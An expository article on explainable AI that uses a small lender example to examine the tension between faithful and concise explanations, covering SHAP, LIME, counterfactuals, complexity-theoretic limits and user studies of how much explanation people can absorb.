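# Accuracy and Clarity in Explanations of AI Decisions

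## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and where does the difficulty lie?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, for a particular person, of why an automated system produced its output. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, and courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The person who receives the explanation, the listener, may be an applicant, a judge, a doctor or the engineer who maintains the system, and these people want different things from it. An applicant may want to understand a refusal, to contest it, or to learn what to change before applying again. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) treats these as three separate aims. An engineer is more likely to be looking for a fault.

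Research on such explanations is called explainable AI. Most of it concerns machine learning, in which engineers choose a general form of model and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. Nobody writes the decision rule by hand, and the resulting model can be very accurate without containing any rule that a person could read.

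### A lender and two applicants

Suppose a lender checks three yes/no facts about every applicant: whether they have a high income, low debts, and a guarantor. The lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and either low debts or a guarantor. Ana has a low income, high debts and no guarantor. Ben has a high income, high debts and no guarantor. The lender refuses both.

This rule is also a model, though a very small one, and the lender can explain it by stating it. Ana can find her case in the rule and work out what would have to change. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. To explain a complex model, they write, one needs a simpler model that approximates it.

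Wachter and colleagues point out that the internal state of a modern system can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which makes it extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she could reason with. A bank could give Ana an accurate and complete printout of every parameter, but she could do nothing with it, since in general no single number in it corresponds to a fact about her.

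Even a simple model becomes unreadable when it is large enough. A linear model's output is a weighted sum of facts, and anyone can look up the weights. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that if hundreds or thousands of facts contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to comprehend it, even with the weights available. They also note that a model's inputs may mean nothing to a human reader. A program that classifies texts often works on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, so an explanation of its output has to use other terms, such as which words the text contains. Listeners also differ in how much they can take in. A specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a lay person would prefer a few weighted facts.

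Companies have reasons to keep models closed, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing applicants from gaming the system. Even if a company chose to publish its model, the problem of the model's size would remain.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes the whole model, such as a full statement of the lender's rule, while a local explanation describes one decision, such as "Ben's debts are high and he has no guarantor." Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the two can involve different facts. For example, having a guarantor matters a good deal to the lender's decisions overall but makes no difference for an applicant with a high income and low debts.

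Much of the technical literature concerns feature importance, an explanation that scores how much each input (or "feature") counted. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It starts from the average output of the model, the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It then adds the applicant's facts one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order in which the facts arrive, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The resulting scores add up to the output for that applicant:

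f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the average output and every other φ is the score of one of the M features. If all combinations of the lender's three facts are equally common, Ana's low income gets the largest share of the blame, and her debts and missing guarantor get smaller, equal shares. Ana could not tell from these scores that no single change would get her the loan.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a local surrogate. It generates many variants of the case in question by removing parts of it, runs the complex model on each variant, and gives more weight to the variants that lie closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a linear one with only a handful of non-zero weights. Formally, it searches for the simple model g that makes the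 following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g approximates the complex model f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and the second measures how complicated g is. The weights of a linear surrogate are feature-importance scores, so surrogate explanations and feature-importance explanations overlap.

In one demonstration, they trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME attributed one prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

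Counterfactual explanations instead state what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who learns that an income of £30,000 led to a refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. They consider the smallest change that produces the other outcome ideal, though they think several different counterfactuals will often serve the listener better than the single closest one. Ben has two equally short counterfactuals, lower debts or a guarantor. Ana's shortest involves two changes at once. Much of the appeal of counterfactuals is that they don't require a description of the model's internals.

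Giving a counterfactual explanation requires some care about the world outside the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares a counterfactual of the form "$5,000 more and you would have been approved" with the reasons American lenders usually give, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The counterfactual is far more precise, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn the extra $5,000 also resets her length of employment. If the model uses length of employment too, the raise may not be enough.

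Feature importance and counterfactuals can also give different answers about the same decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) compares the two for an automated hiring decision. The counterfactual identifies the programming language Python as the skill to add. SHAP ranks Python below several other features, but changing those features might not alter the outcome, so an applicant who received only the ranking could easily work on the wrong thing. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) reports a similar difference for a credit decision. The importance weights suggested that loan size was the main reason for refusal, but when the comparison was limited to similar applicants, who had asked for similar sums, annual income replaced loan size in the counterfactual explanations.

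Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now commonly produce another kind of explanation called a chain of thought. This is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. SHAP and LIME are outside tools that someone applies to a model, whereas a chain of thought comes from the model itself, in ordinary prose. That makes it easy to read, and easy to mistake for a transcript of the computation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the question is whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process.

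### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system does, though definitions vary a little. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) refers to the model's true reasoning process, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to its behaviour on a particular input. Behaviour is easier to check than reasoning because one can change the input and observe the output.

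An explanation can fall short of faithfulness by containing something false or by leaving something out. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished these failings with two terms from formal logic, then tested their effects on users of a music recommender. An explanation's soundness is the degree to which everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and its completeness is the degree to which it covers all of what the system does ("the whole truth"). Describing a system of weighted features as a set of rules reduces soundness, while correctly describing only part of the system's reasoning reduces completeness. Shanklin and colleagues note that some papers use "completeness" to mean faithfulness as a whole.

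In the lender's case, "we approve everyone with a high income" is unsound because the lender refused Ben, who has a high income. "We never approve anyone with a low income" is sound because it has no exceptions, but it is incomplete because it leaves out debts and guarantors.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a listener, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender told Ana that she had not been in her job long enough, most people would find the reason sensible. The rule does not use that fact, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this may be the worst combination. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's real reasoning. If it is not, she gives legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

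Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not help here. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not have needed it. They are just as wary of measuring whether explanations help people do their work. A tool could, for example, highlight random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and their results would improve, even though the highlighted words had no bearing on any answer.

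The distinction is more pressing for language models because they are trained to produce fluent text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their explanations can be coherent and persuasive but fail to reflect the computations that led to the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training favours plausibility at the expense of faithfulness, and that most evaluations of models' self-explanations check only plausibility. It also calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, so its claim about training is more an argument about incentives than a measured result.

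### Where the difficulty lies

Conciseness and accuracy conflict in explanations of AI decisions. No listener could follow a full account of how a network with millions of nodes produced one output, and an account short enough to follow no longer fully matches what the network did. LIME's formula has one term for accuracy and one for simplicity, and a simpler surrogate will usually imitate the model less closely. The conflict barely arises for a rule as small as the lender's, but even an explanation of that rule can be too short.

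Suppose the lender writes to Ana: "Your income is too low." The sentence is true and easy to understand. Ana finds a better-paid job and applies again. She now has a high income, high debts and no guarantor, just as Ben did, and the lender refuses her again. The letter left out the half of the rule that she needed for her second application.

That letter passes one standard test of faithfulness and fails another. A test of sufficiency keeps the facts that an explanation names, removes the rest, and checks whether the output stays the same. A test of comprehensiveness removes the named facts and checks whether the output changes. In Ana's case, removing a bad mark means replacing it with a good one. If her income stays low and everything else improves, the lender still refuses, so the letter passes the sufficiency test. If only her income improves, the lender also refuses, so the letter fails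 the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute such disagreements to ambiguity in the explanations themselves, since a list of reasons may mean either that these facts were enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on them. Ana will probably read her letter in the second sense, which is false.

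If a decision depends on three facts, the lender can repair the omission with one more sentence. If it depends on thousands, a complete explanation would be longer than Ana would read. Barocas and colleagues note that an explanation covering every feature of a large model would overwhelm its recipient, and that American lenders give no more than four reasons. If the model uses four thousand facts, four reasons cover only one in a thousand. Any of the omitted facts may determine whether acting on a stated reason makes any difference, as debts and the guarantor did for Ana.

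Somebody therefore has to choose which reasons to state, and the choice is difficult. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It uses a method related to SHAP to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score among the factors, then reports the factors with the largest shares. In their worked example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors.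 If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve does not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues point out that this approach fails when either of two defects is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting one leaves the penalty in place and so neither gets any credit. Ana's refusal has this structure, since her low income alone would be enough to have her application refused, and so would her high debts combined with the lack of a guarantor. All three facts would therefore score zero, and the lender would have no reason to give her.

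## Why can't a short explanation be completely faithful to a complex model?

The lender's three yes/no facts allow eight kinds of applicant. Suppose all eight are equally common. The lender approves the three kinds that have a high income and also have low debts, a guarantor, or both. The description "Always refuse" uses none of the facts but still matches the lender's decision for five of the eight kinds. "Approve if income is high" matches seven. It is wrong only for applicants like Ben, who have a high income, high debts and no guarantor.

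An explanation can grow longer without becoming more accurate, and here adding a second fact brings no improvement. A rule that uses income and debts must treat Ben the same as an applicant who shares his income and debts but has a guarantor. The lender refuses Ben and approves the other applicant, so the rule gets one of them wrong. A rule that uses income and guarantor has the same problem, and one that ignores income matches at most five of the lender's eight decisions. Only the full rule matches all eight.

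These scores also depend on who applies, even if the lender's own rule stays the same. If people like Ben make up 40% of applicants, the income rule agrees with the lender only 60% of the time. If the other seven kinds of applicants share the remaining 60% equally, "always refuse" agrees 74% of the time, more than the income rule, and "approve if income is high and debts are low" agrees 91% of the time. If nobody like Ben ever applies, the income rule agrees every time.

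### A price for each added fact

LIME's formula, L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), makes the trade-off between accuracy and length explicit. The first term is the error a simple model g makes in imitating the complex model f near one case, and the second is the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues choose g from a family of models that people can in principle read, such as linear models, decision trees or lists of rules. Its complexity could be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. While f works on the original inputs, g works on a list of zeros and ones that records which readable components, such as words, are present.

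The same two terms can describe an explanation of a whole model. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define error and complexity for any region of inputs. The region can be a small ball around one case or the set of all inputs that the model is meant to handle. For the lender, let the error be the share of applicants that a rule gets wrong, and let each fact that the rule names cost λ. With all eight kinds of applicant equally common, the totals are:

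| Best rule with this many facts | Facts named | Matches | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always refuse" | 0 | 5 of 8 | 3/8 |
| "Approve if income is high" | 1 | 7 of 8 | 1/8 + λ |
| "Approve if income is high and debts are low" | 2 | 7 of 8 | 1/8 + 2λ |
| The full rule | 3 | 8 of 8 | 3λ |

The income rule has the lowest total when λ, the penalty per fact, is between 1/16 and 1/4. Moving from no facts to one reduces the error by 1/4, so it lowers the total only if λ is less than 1/4. Moving from one fact to three removes the last 1/8 of error but adds two facts, so it lowers the total only if λ is less than 1/16. A two-fact rule is not the best for any λ above zero.

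The formula doesn't determine λ, which is how much disagreement with the model someone will accept to shorten the explanation by one fact. A lender might reasonably set it higher for an applicant's letter than for an auditor's file. The best rule also depends on the mix of applicants. If people like Ben make up 40% of them and the other kinds are equally common, the full rule has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.086, "always refuse" has the lowest when λ is above that, and the income rule never does.

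Fossemò and colleagues use two limits instead of a penalty for complexity. An explanation's error must be within a tolerance ε of the smallest error that any candidate achieves, and its complexity must not exceed a threshold κ. In the lender's case with equally common applicants, no rule meets both a threshold of two facts and a tolerance below 1/8, so even a model this small can lack an explanation as short and accurate as someone asks for.

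### Complexity as program length

Counting facts works for the lender, but a claim about all explanations of all models needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on the format. Theorists often use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A table of a million refusals has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a table of a million decisions with no pattern has high complexity because the program has to contain the table.

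Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any program that produces the required output is an upper limit.

Almost every possible rule on twenty yes/no facts has no short exact statement, because there are far more rules than short programs. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have a complexity of k or less. Three yes/no facts allow 8 kinds of applicant and therefore 2^8, or 256, different rules. Twenty facts allow 1,048,576 kinds of applicant and 2^1,048,576 rules. Programs of up to 100,000 bits, or about 14,000 characters, can express fewer than 2^100,001 of these, a tiny fraction. This doesn't show that any particular lender's rule is complex, since lenders do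 not pick their rules at random.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) applies this measure to explanations. He treats the model f and the explanation g as functions from inputs to outputs, with complexities K(f) and K(g). His central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g give different outputs on at least one input.

If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) would then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

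The result follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It applies to explanations in any format, including rules, trees, weighted sums and formats not yet invented, provided that the explanation is exact enough to determine an output for every input.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. A model can be far more complex than an explanation that almost always agrees with it. For example, a lender might look at twenty facts and approve everyone with a high income, but reverse the decision for 1,000 arbitrarily chosen kinds of applicant. An exact explanation has to identify these exceptions, which generally takes about 11,500 bits. "Approve if income is high" omits them all but still matches the lender's decisions for 99.9% of the kinds of applicant.

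The inputs on which an explanation and the model differ may also never occur. Rao states in a lemma that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero, but this is false if those inputs have no chance of occurring. If nobody like Ben applies, the income rule has an average error of zero even though it is simpler than the lender's rule.

This gap weakens Rao's policy conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. His argument relies on a lower limit for the error on the worst input. For a yes/no model, that limit is as high as it can be, because any wrong answer is the largest possible error. For a model that outputs a score on a continuous scale, the limit is zero, because two different scores can be arbitrarily close. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as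 the model's complexity moves further beyond what a person can handle, but nothing in the formula grows with complexity. The theorem also doesn't prevent a regulator from requiring a small average error instead of no errors at all.

### Explanation as lossy compression

Some compressed files, such as zip archives, preserve the original exactly. Lossy compression, used in JPEG photographs, discards detail to save more space. A short explanation of a complex model is also lossy, so it can't be perfectly accurate, and what matters is how much shorter a given amount of error makes it.

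Information theory has an exact answer for the hardest case, a very large table of yes/no decisions in which a coin toss settled each entry. If a description may get a share δ of the entries wrong, the fraction of the table's full length that it needs is about

1 − H(δ), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

When the decisions contain no pattern, a description with no errors has to be as long as the full table of decisions. Allowing an error rate of 10% reduces the length to 53% of the table, 11% reduces it to half, and 25% reduces it to 19%. At 50%, no description is necessary, because "always refuse" is just as accurate. Allowing the first few errors shortens the description the most.

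Rao links his measure to this theory. Up to a constant, an explanation with a given error can be no shorter than the best lossy compression of the model with the same error. But his theorem about random yes/no rules is too strong. It states that, with high probability, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. By the formula above, an explanation half the length of the table can have an error of only 11%. Rao's calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length.

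Useful models usually give similar applicants similar scores. Mathematicians describe this smoothness with a constant L, meaning that a small change in the inputs changes the output by at most L times the size of the change. For smooth models, Rao constructs an explanation by dividing the space of inputs into a grid of small cubes and giving each cube the model's score at its centre. A finer grid reduces the error.

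The trouble is the number of cubes. Suppose that every input runs from 0 to 1, that L is 1, and that the explanation may be off by 0.1. With two inputs, a grid of 8 by 8, or 64 cubes, is enough. With ten inputs, the same construction needs 16 divisions along each of the ten directions, which comes to about 1.1 trillion cubes. In general, for d inputs and a tolerance δ, the length of the explanation is at most of the order of

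(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ)

This is an upper limit. A table of this size is sufficient, but a much shorter explanation may exist. For example, the average of ten inputs is a smooth function, and one short sentence states it exactly. Rao also claims a lower limit, which would make the exponential growth unavoidable for every smooth model, but the claim fails for a model that gives everybody the same score. The proof treats L as a guarantee that the output varies, when L only limits how much it can vary. A count of programs like the earlier one can show that some smooth models need explanations of roughly this size, but not that a particular bank's model is one of them.

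Real inputs also tend to occupy only a small part of the input space. In Rao's example, records with 1,000 inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, which reduces the exponent in the limit from 1,000 to 10. An explanation can be much shorter if it has to be accurate only for people who might actually apply, rather than for every conceivable applicant.

Restricting the explanation to the neighbourhood of one case can also reduce its error. Rao proves that, for the same limit on complexity, the worst error of the best local explanation is never larger than that of the best global one, because a local explanation has less to cover.

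How much shorter a local explanation can be depends on the case. The lender refuses Ana and all three of her neighbours (the applicants who differ from her in exactly one fact), so "always refuse" is a perfect local explanation and names no facts. Among Ben's neighbours, the lender refuses the one with a low income but approves the one with low debts and the one with a guarantor. A perfect local explanation for Ben is "approve if debts are low or there is a guarantor", which uses two facts, one fewer than the full rule.

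Ana's local explanation is short and accurate, but it gives her no reason for the refusal. The same is true of the local explanations in Rao's theorem about smooth models. Their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. His proof works when the neighbourhood is so small that a single score describes all of it to within the tolerance. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the space into cells that each have their own score, but he does not count the bits those scores take up. He therefore establishes only that "everyone near you scores about 0.4" is a short explanation.

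LIME has a related problem. Its premise is that the smaller the neighbourhood around a case, the simpler the model's behaviour and the better a linear surrogate can imitate it. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that the surrogate may instead degenerate as the neighbourhood shrinks towards zero, and they proposed a modified method to prevent this. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes several other variants that aim to make LIME's surrogates more consistent and more accurate near the case.

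### A limit that includes performance

Rao's theorem applies to any complex model, even a needlessly complex one that a bank could replace with a simpler model without losing anything. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) ask whether a system that performs well at a complicated task could have a short and completely faithful explanation.

Their definition of a completely faithful explanation allows for systems that include an element of chance, as chatbots do. Given an input x, the system produces each possible output y with some probability Q(y|x). An explanation e_x of its behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute all of these probabilities from it, to any precision. Writing b for the maximum number of bits per character, Suzuki and Wang prove that

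−log Q(y|x) + b|e_x| + 2 log(b|e_x| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term measures performance. If y is the correct or desired output, a good system gives it a high probability, and the term is small. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and 1/1,024 gives 10. The second term is the length of the explanation in bits, where |e_x| is the number of characters in it. The third is a correction that grows very slowly with that length. On the right, C(y|x) is a form of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

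The inequality holds because a faithful explanation helps to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can work out the probability of every output. They can then use a code that gives likelier outputs shorter codewords, in which y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces y from x. The shortest such program has length C(y|x), so this one must be at least that long.

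Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over the inputs and correct outputs that the system meets in use. From the result they conclude that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The task is complex, so the average of C(y|x) is large.
- The system performs well, so the average of −log Q(y|x) is small.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- The explanation is short enough for a person to interpret.

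Giving up any one of these conditions removes the conflict. If the task is only to repeat the input, a perfect system has a one-line explanation. If weaker performance is acceptable, the operator can use a model simple enough to show in full. If length does not matter, the model's parameter file is a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a language model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night at normal speed gets through about 4 billion bits of text a year, so reading the file once would take 14 years. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the parts of the system's behaviour that matter for the purpose.

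The inequality is less restrictive than this example suggests. C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can always contain the output and print it. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of one output to be much longer than the output itself. The minimum length it sets is at most about 200 words for a chatbot's 200-word answer, though for a large image it can still be far more than anyone would read. The parameter file is vastly longer than this minimum, and the inequality doesn't settle whether an explanation of intermediate length would be enough.

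Randomness also weakens the constraint. If an output is hard to compress only because it contains the results of many coin tosses, even a perfect system gives it a low probability. The performance term is then large, leaving little for the explanation to account for. Suzuki and Wang state that the two quantities do not generally cancel in this way.

It is hard to establish how often they fail to cancel in practice, because nobody can measure the average complexity of a real task. Suzuki and Wang instead hypothesize that no short program will ever perform well at tasks such as writing text, on the grounds that nothing before large language models did. Their theorem rules out only a perfectly faithful short explanation. They leave partly faithful explanations for future work, including how long an explanation must be if it can be wrong 1% of the time.

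### A single yes/no decision

The inequality does not limit how short an explanation of Ana's refusal can be. The lender applies a fixed rule, so the probability of refusing her is 1, and −log 1 is 0. C(refuse | Ana) is at most a small constant, because a very short program can print the word "refuse" whatever Ana's circumstances are. The inequality therefore requires only that the explanation be at least as long as some constant, which may be zero or less.

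Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the output is 'refuse' with probability 1" is a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on Ana's application, because a fixed program can read the probability of both possible outputs from it. This is not a fault in the proof. The explanation is short, easy to understand and accurate, but it contains only what Ana already knew, that the lender had refused her.

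The definition concerns outputs, but Ana wants reasons. Suzuki and Wang observe that their argument also covers a system's internal workings if the internal values count as part of the output. In a large network, a faithful explanation would then have to reproduce a list of perhaps billions of numbers, and Ana still would not find her reasons in it. Anything an applicant would normally call an explanation falls between the bare decision and this full list, and the inequality does not determine how long it must be.

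The limit applies again when an explanation has to cover many decisions. Suppose the input x is a list of a million applicants and the output y is the list of decisions about them. If the decisions follow no simple pattern, C(y|x) can be as large as a million bits, and a completely faithful explanation has to be about that long. If the list includes every possible applicant and a fixed yes/no rule makes the decisions, this amounts to Rao's result that an exact account of a model cannot be simpler than the model. Both results therefore concern accounts of how a system treats people in general. Ana needs only part of such an account to know what would happen if she applied again with a higher income.

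### Program length and mental effort

Rao equates the Kolmogorov complexity of an explanation with the least mental effort needed to understand it, but he gives no evidence for this. The two can differ in either direction. "Approve if the application number is prime" is a very short rule, but hardly anyone could apply it to a twenty-digit number without a computer. An alphabetical list of 10,000 approved applicants is long and may have no shorter equivalent, yet anyone can find a name in it within a minute.

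Suzuki and Wang make a weaker assumption, that a very long explanation is impossible to interpret because people can read and remember only so much. They don't claim that short explanations are easy to understand. One objection is that a long explanation could still be interpretable if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They reply that a regular text has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one does either. The alphabetical list is a harder case because a person can use it without reading most of it. They also acknowledge that their measure ignores how long a program takes to run, which is why the prime-number rule counts as simple.

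Both theorems also contain a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. This constant makes little difference for a 56-billion-bit model, but a 500-character refusal letter is only about 3,500 bits long, so the vocabulary the writer and reader share can matter as much as the complexity of the rule. "Your debt-to-income ratio is too high" is enough for an applicant who knows the term, while another applicant needs a paragraph to learn the same thing.

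## How much of an explanation can a listener take in?

Program length doesn't account for the limits of the person who has to follow the explanation. Psychologists study these limits mainly through working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller observed that people can immediately repeat back about seven items. He was cautious about the figure and, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can also tell apart about six or seven categories.

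Miller's items were chunks, units that a person already knows. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as three American agencies, the CIA, FBI and NSA. The term "debt-to-income ratio" is likewise one chunk for an applicant who already knows it.

Later research lowered the estimate. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* recounts that the psychologist Nelson Cowan summarized data putting the limit at three to five items when people cannot group the items or draw on long-term memory. The limit is not settled, and *A balancing act of the brain* proposes that adults normally work with four or five items but have a reserve that takes them up to seven.

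These figures do not set a maximum number of reasons for a refusal letter. *Regulating Memory Use* points out that most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which people try to remember as much as possible, which they rarely do in everyday life. American lenders give at most four reasons, which happens to match Cowan's estimate, but an applicant can keep the letter and reread it. She still needs working memory to combine the reasons, for example to work out whether a better job would be enough to get the loan.

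People seem to forget how items are connected before they forget the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorize word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word from the list. Longer lists led to more errors, but people mostly confused the correct word with another word on the list and very rarely chose a word from outside it. If explanations work the same way, someone who reads a long list of feature-importance scores may remember which features were on it but mix up which counted most.

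Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, applies these limits to learning. Intrinsic load is the mental effort the subject itself requires, and it depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. Extraneous load is the effort that poor presentation adds. The lender's rule has some intrinsic load because a guarantor matters only for an applicant with a high income and high debts. If the lender sent Ana a list of numbered codes and printed their meanings on another sheet, the effort of looking them up would be extraneous load.

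A lender can reduce extraneous load by rewriting the letter, without making it less accurate. Intrinsic load is harder to reduce, because either the listener has to learn enough about the subject to treat several elements as one chunk, or the explanation has to leave something out. Clarity and accuracy therefore conflict only to the extent that the difficulty is intrinsic.

### Four ways to explain a playlist

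Kulesza and colleagues tested how much soundness and completeness people can handle in an explanation. They expected the truest and fullest explanations to overload people and a middle level to work best. Their 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old, and none had a background in computer science.

Each participant named five musical artists. A program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found the 15 with the most similar taste, and used their listening habits to pick 20 more artists. To choose among 500 popular songs by these artists, it used 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about features such as tempo, loudness and energy. Every tree predicted whether the participant would like a song, and the program recommended the eight songs with the strongest agreement among the trees.

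The participants listened to these songs and read explanations on paper. Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness by changing the account of why the program had chosen a song, and completeness by changing how much of the rest they described:

| Explanation | Reason for choosing the song | Similar users shown | Program's confidence | Chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and full | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
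| True but partial | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Middling | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Full but oversimplified | One feature, from a tree with a single question | 15 | Yes | Yes |

After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it, and a questionnaire followed at the end. Both were meant to assess the participant's mental model, or internal picture of how the program worked. Participants gained points for correct statements, such as naming a feature the program used, and lost points for incorrect ones, such as naming a feature it did not use. Kulesza and colleagues converted the net score to a scale from 0 to 10.

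Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Participants with true and full explanations achieved three of the top four scores, and the best score overall was 8.4. Those with full but oversimplified explanations had the second-highest average, while those with true but partial ones formed some of the worst mental models. Most of those with middling explanations scored near the bottom. Participants with full explanations named an average of 5.5 correct features and 4.6 incorrect ones, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for everyone else.

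Oversimplification also had drawbacks. The three lowest trust ratings came from people given the oversimplified explanations, one of whom could not understand why the sheets repeatedly covered loudness but never energy. Kulesza and colleagues also write that very low soundness increased mental demand, but they report only a combined score, which subtracts mental demand, effort and frustration from the benefits participants perceived. The oversimplified explanations did best on that score.

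True explanations were not easy to follow either. The people who saw a sample of the 100 trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3 for the others. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that these complicated sheets drew attention away from the rest of the material. They note that participants with true explanations looked at the chart of the whole process 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 for those with oversimplified explanations. However, half of the people with true explanations never received the chart. If the average includes them, the four who did receive it looked at it an average of 1.6 times, slightly more often than the participants with oversimplified explanations.

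The study is too small to settle much. Three of the groups had four members and the middling group had five. If the explanations made no difference and luck alone determined the ranking, one of the four groups would still take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time.

The scoring also put some participants at a disadvantage. Kulesza and colleagues marked participants down for describing the program's reasoning as a single path through a decision tree, but the middling explanation showed only one tree. A participant who understood that sheet perfectly could lose points by repeating it. This group's low scores may be due more to the sheet's inaccuracy than to any difficulty in following it.

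The study does show that some ordinary people can cope well with a detailed explanation. But its sessions lasted up to two hours, with a researcher asking questions after every song, and few people would give a refusal letter that much attention.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues tested several kinds of complexity separately in a much larger set of experiments. They wrote rules that described which foods an imaginary alien liked in various situations, or which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of the alien, so they had to rely on the explanation. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other conditions for the analysis.

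Each participant saw rules of varying complexity and did three kinds of task. They predicted what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. Lage and colleagues estimated how much time each addition to the rules cost:

| Addition to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, foods |
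|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

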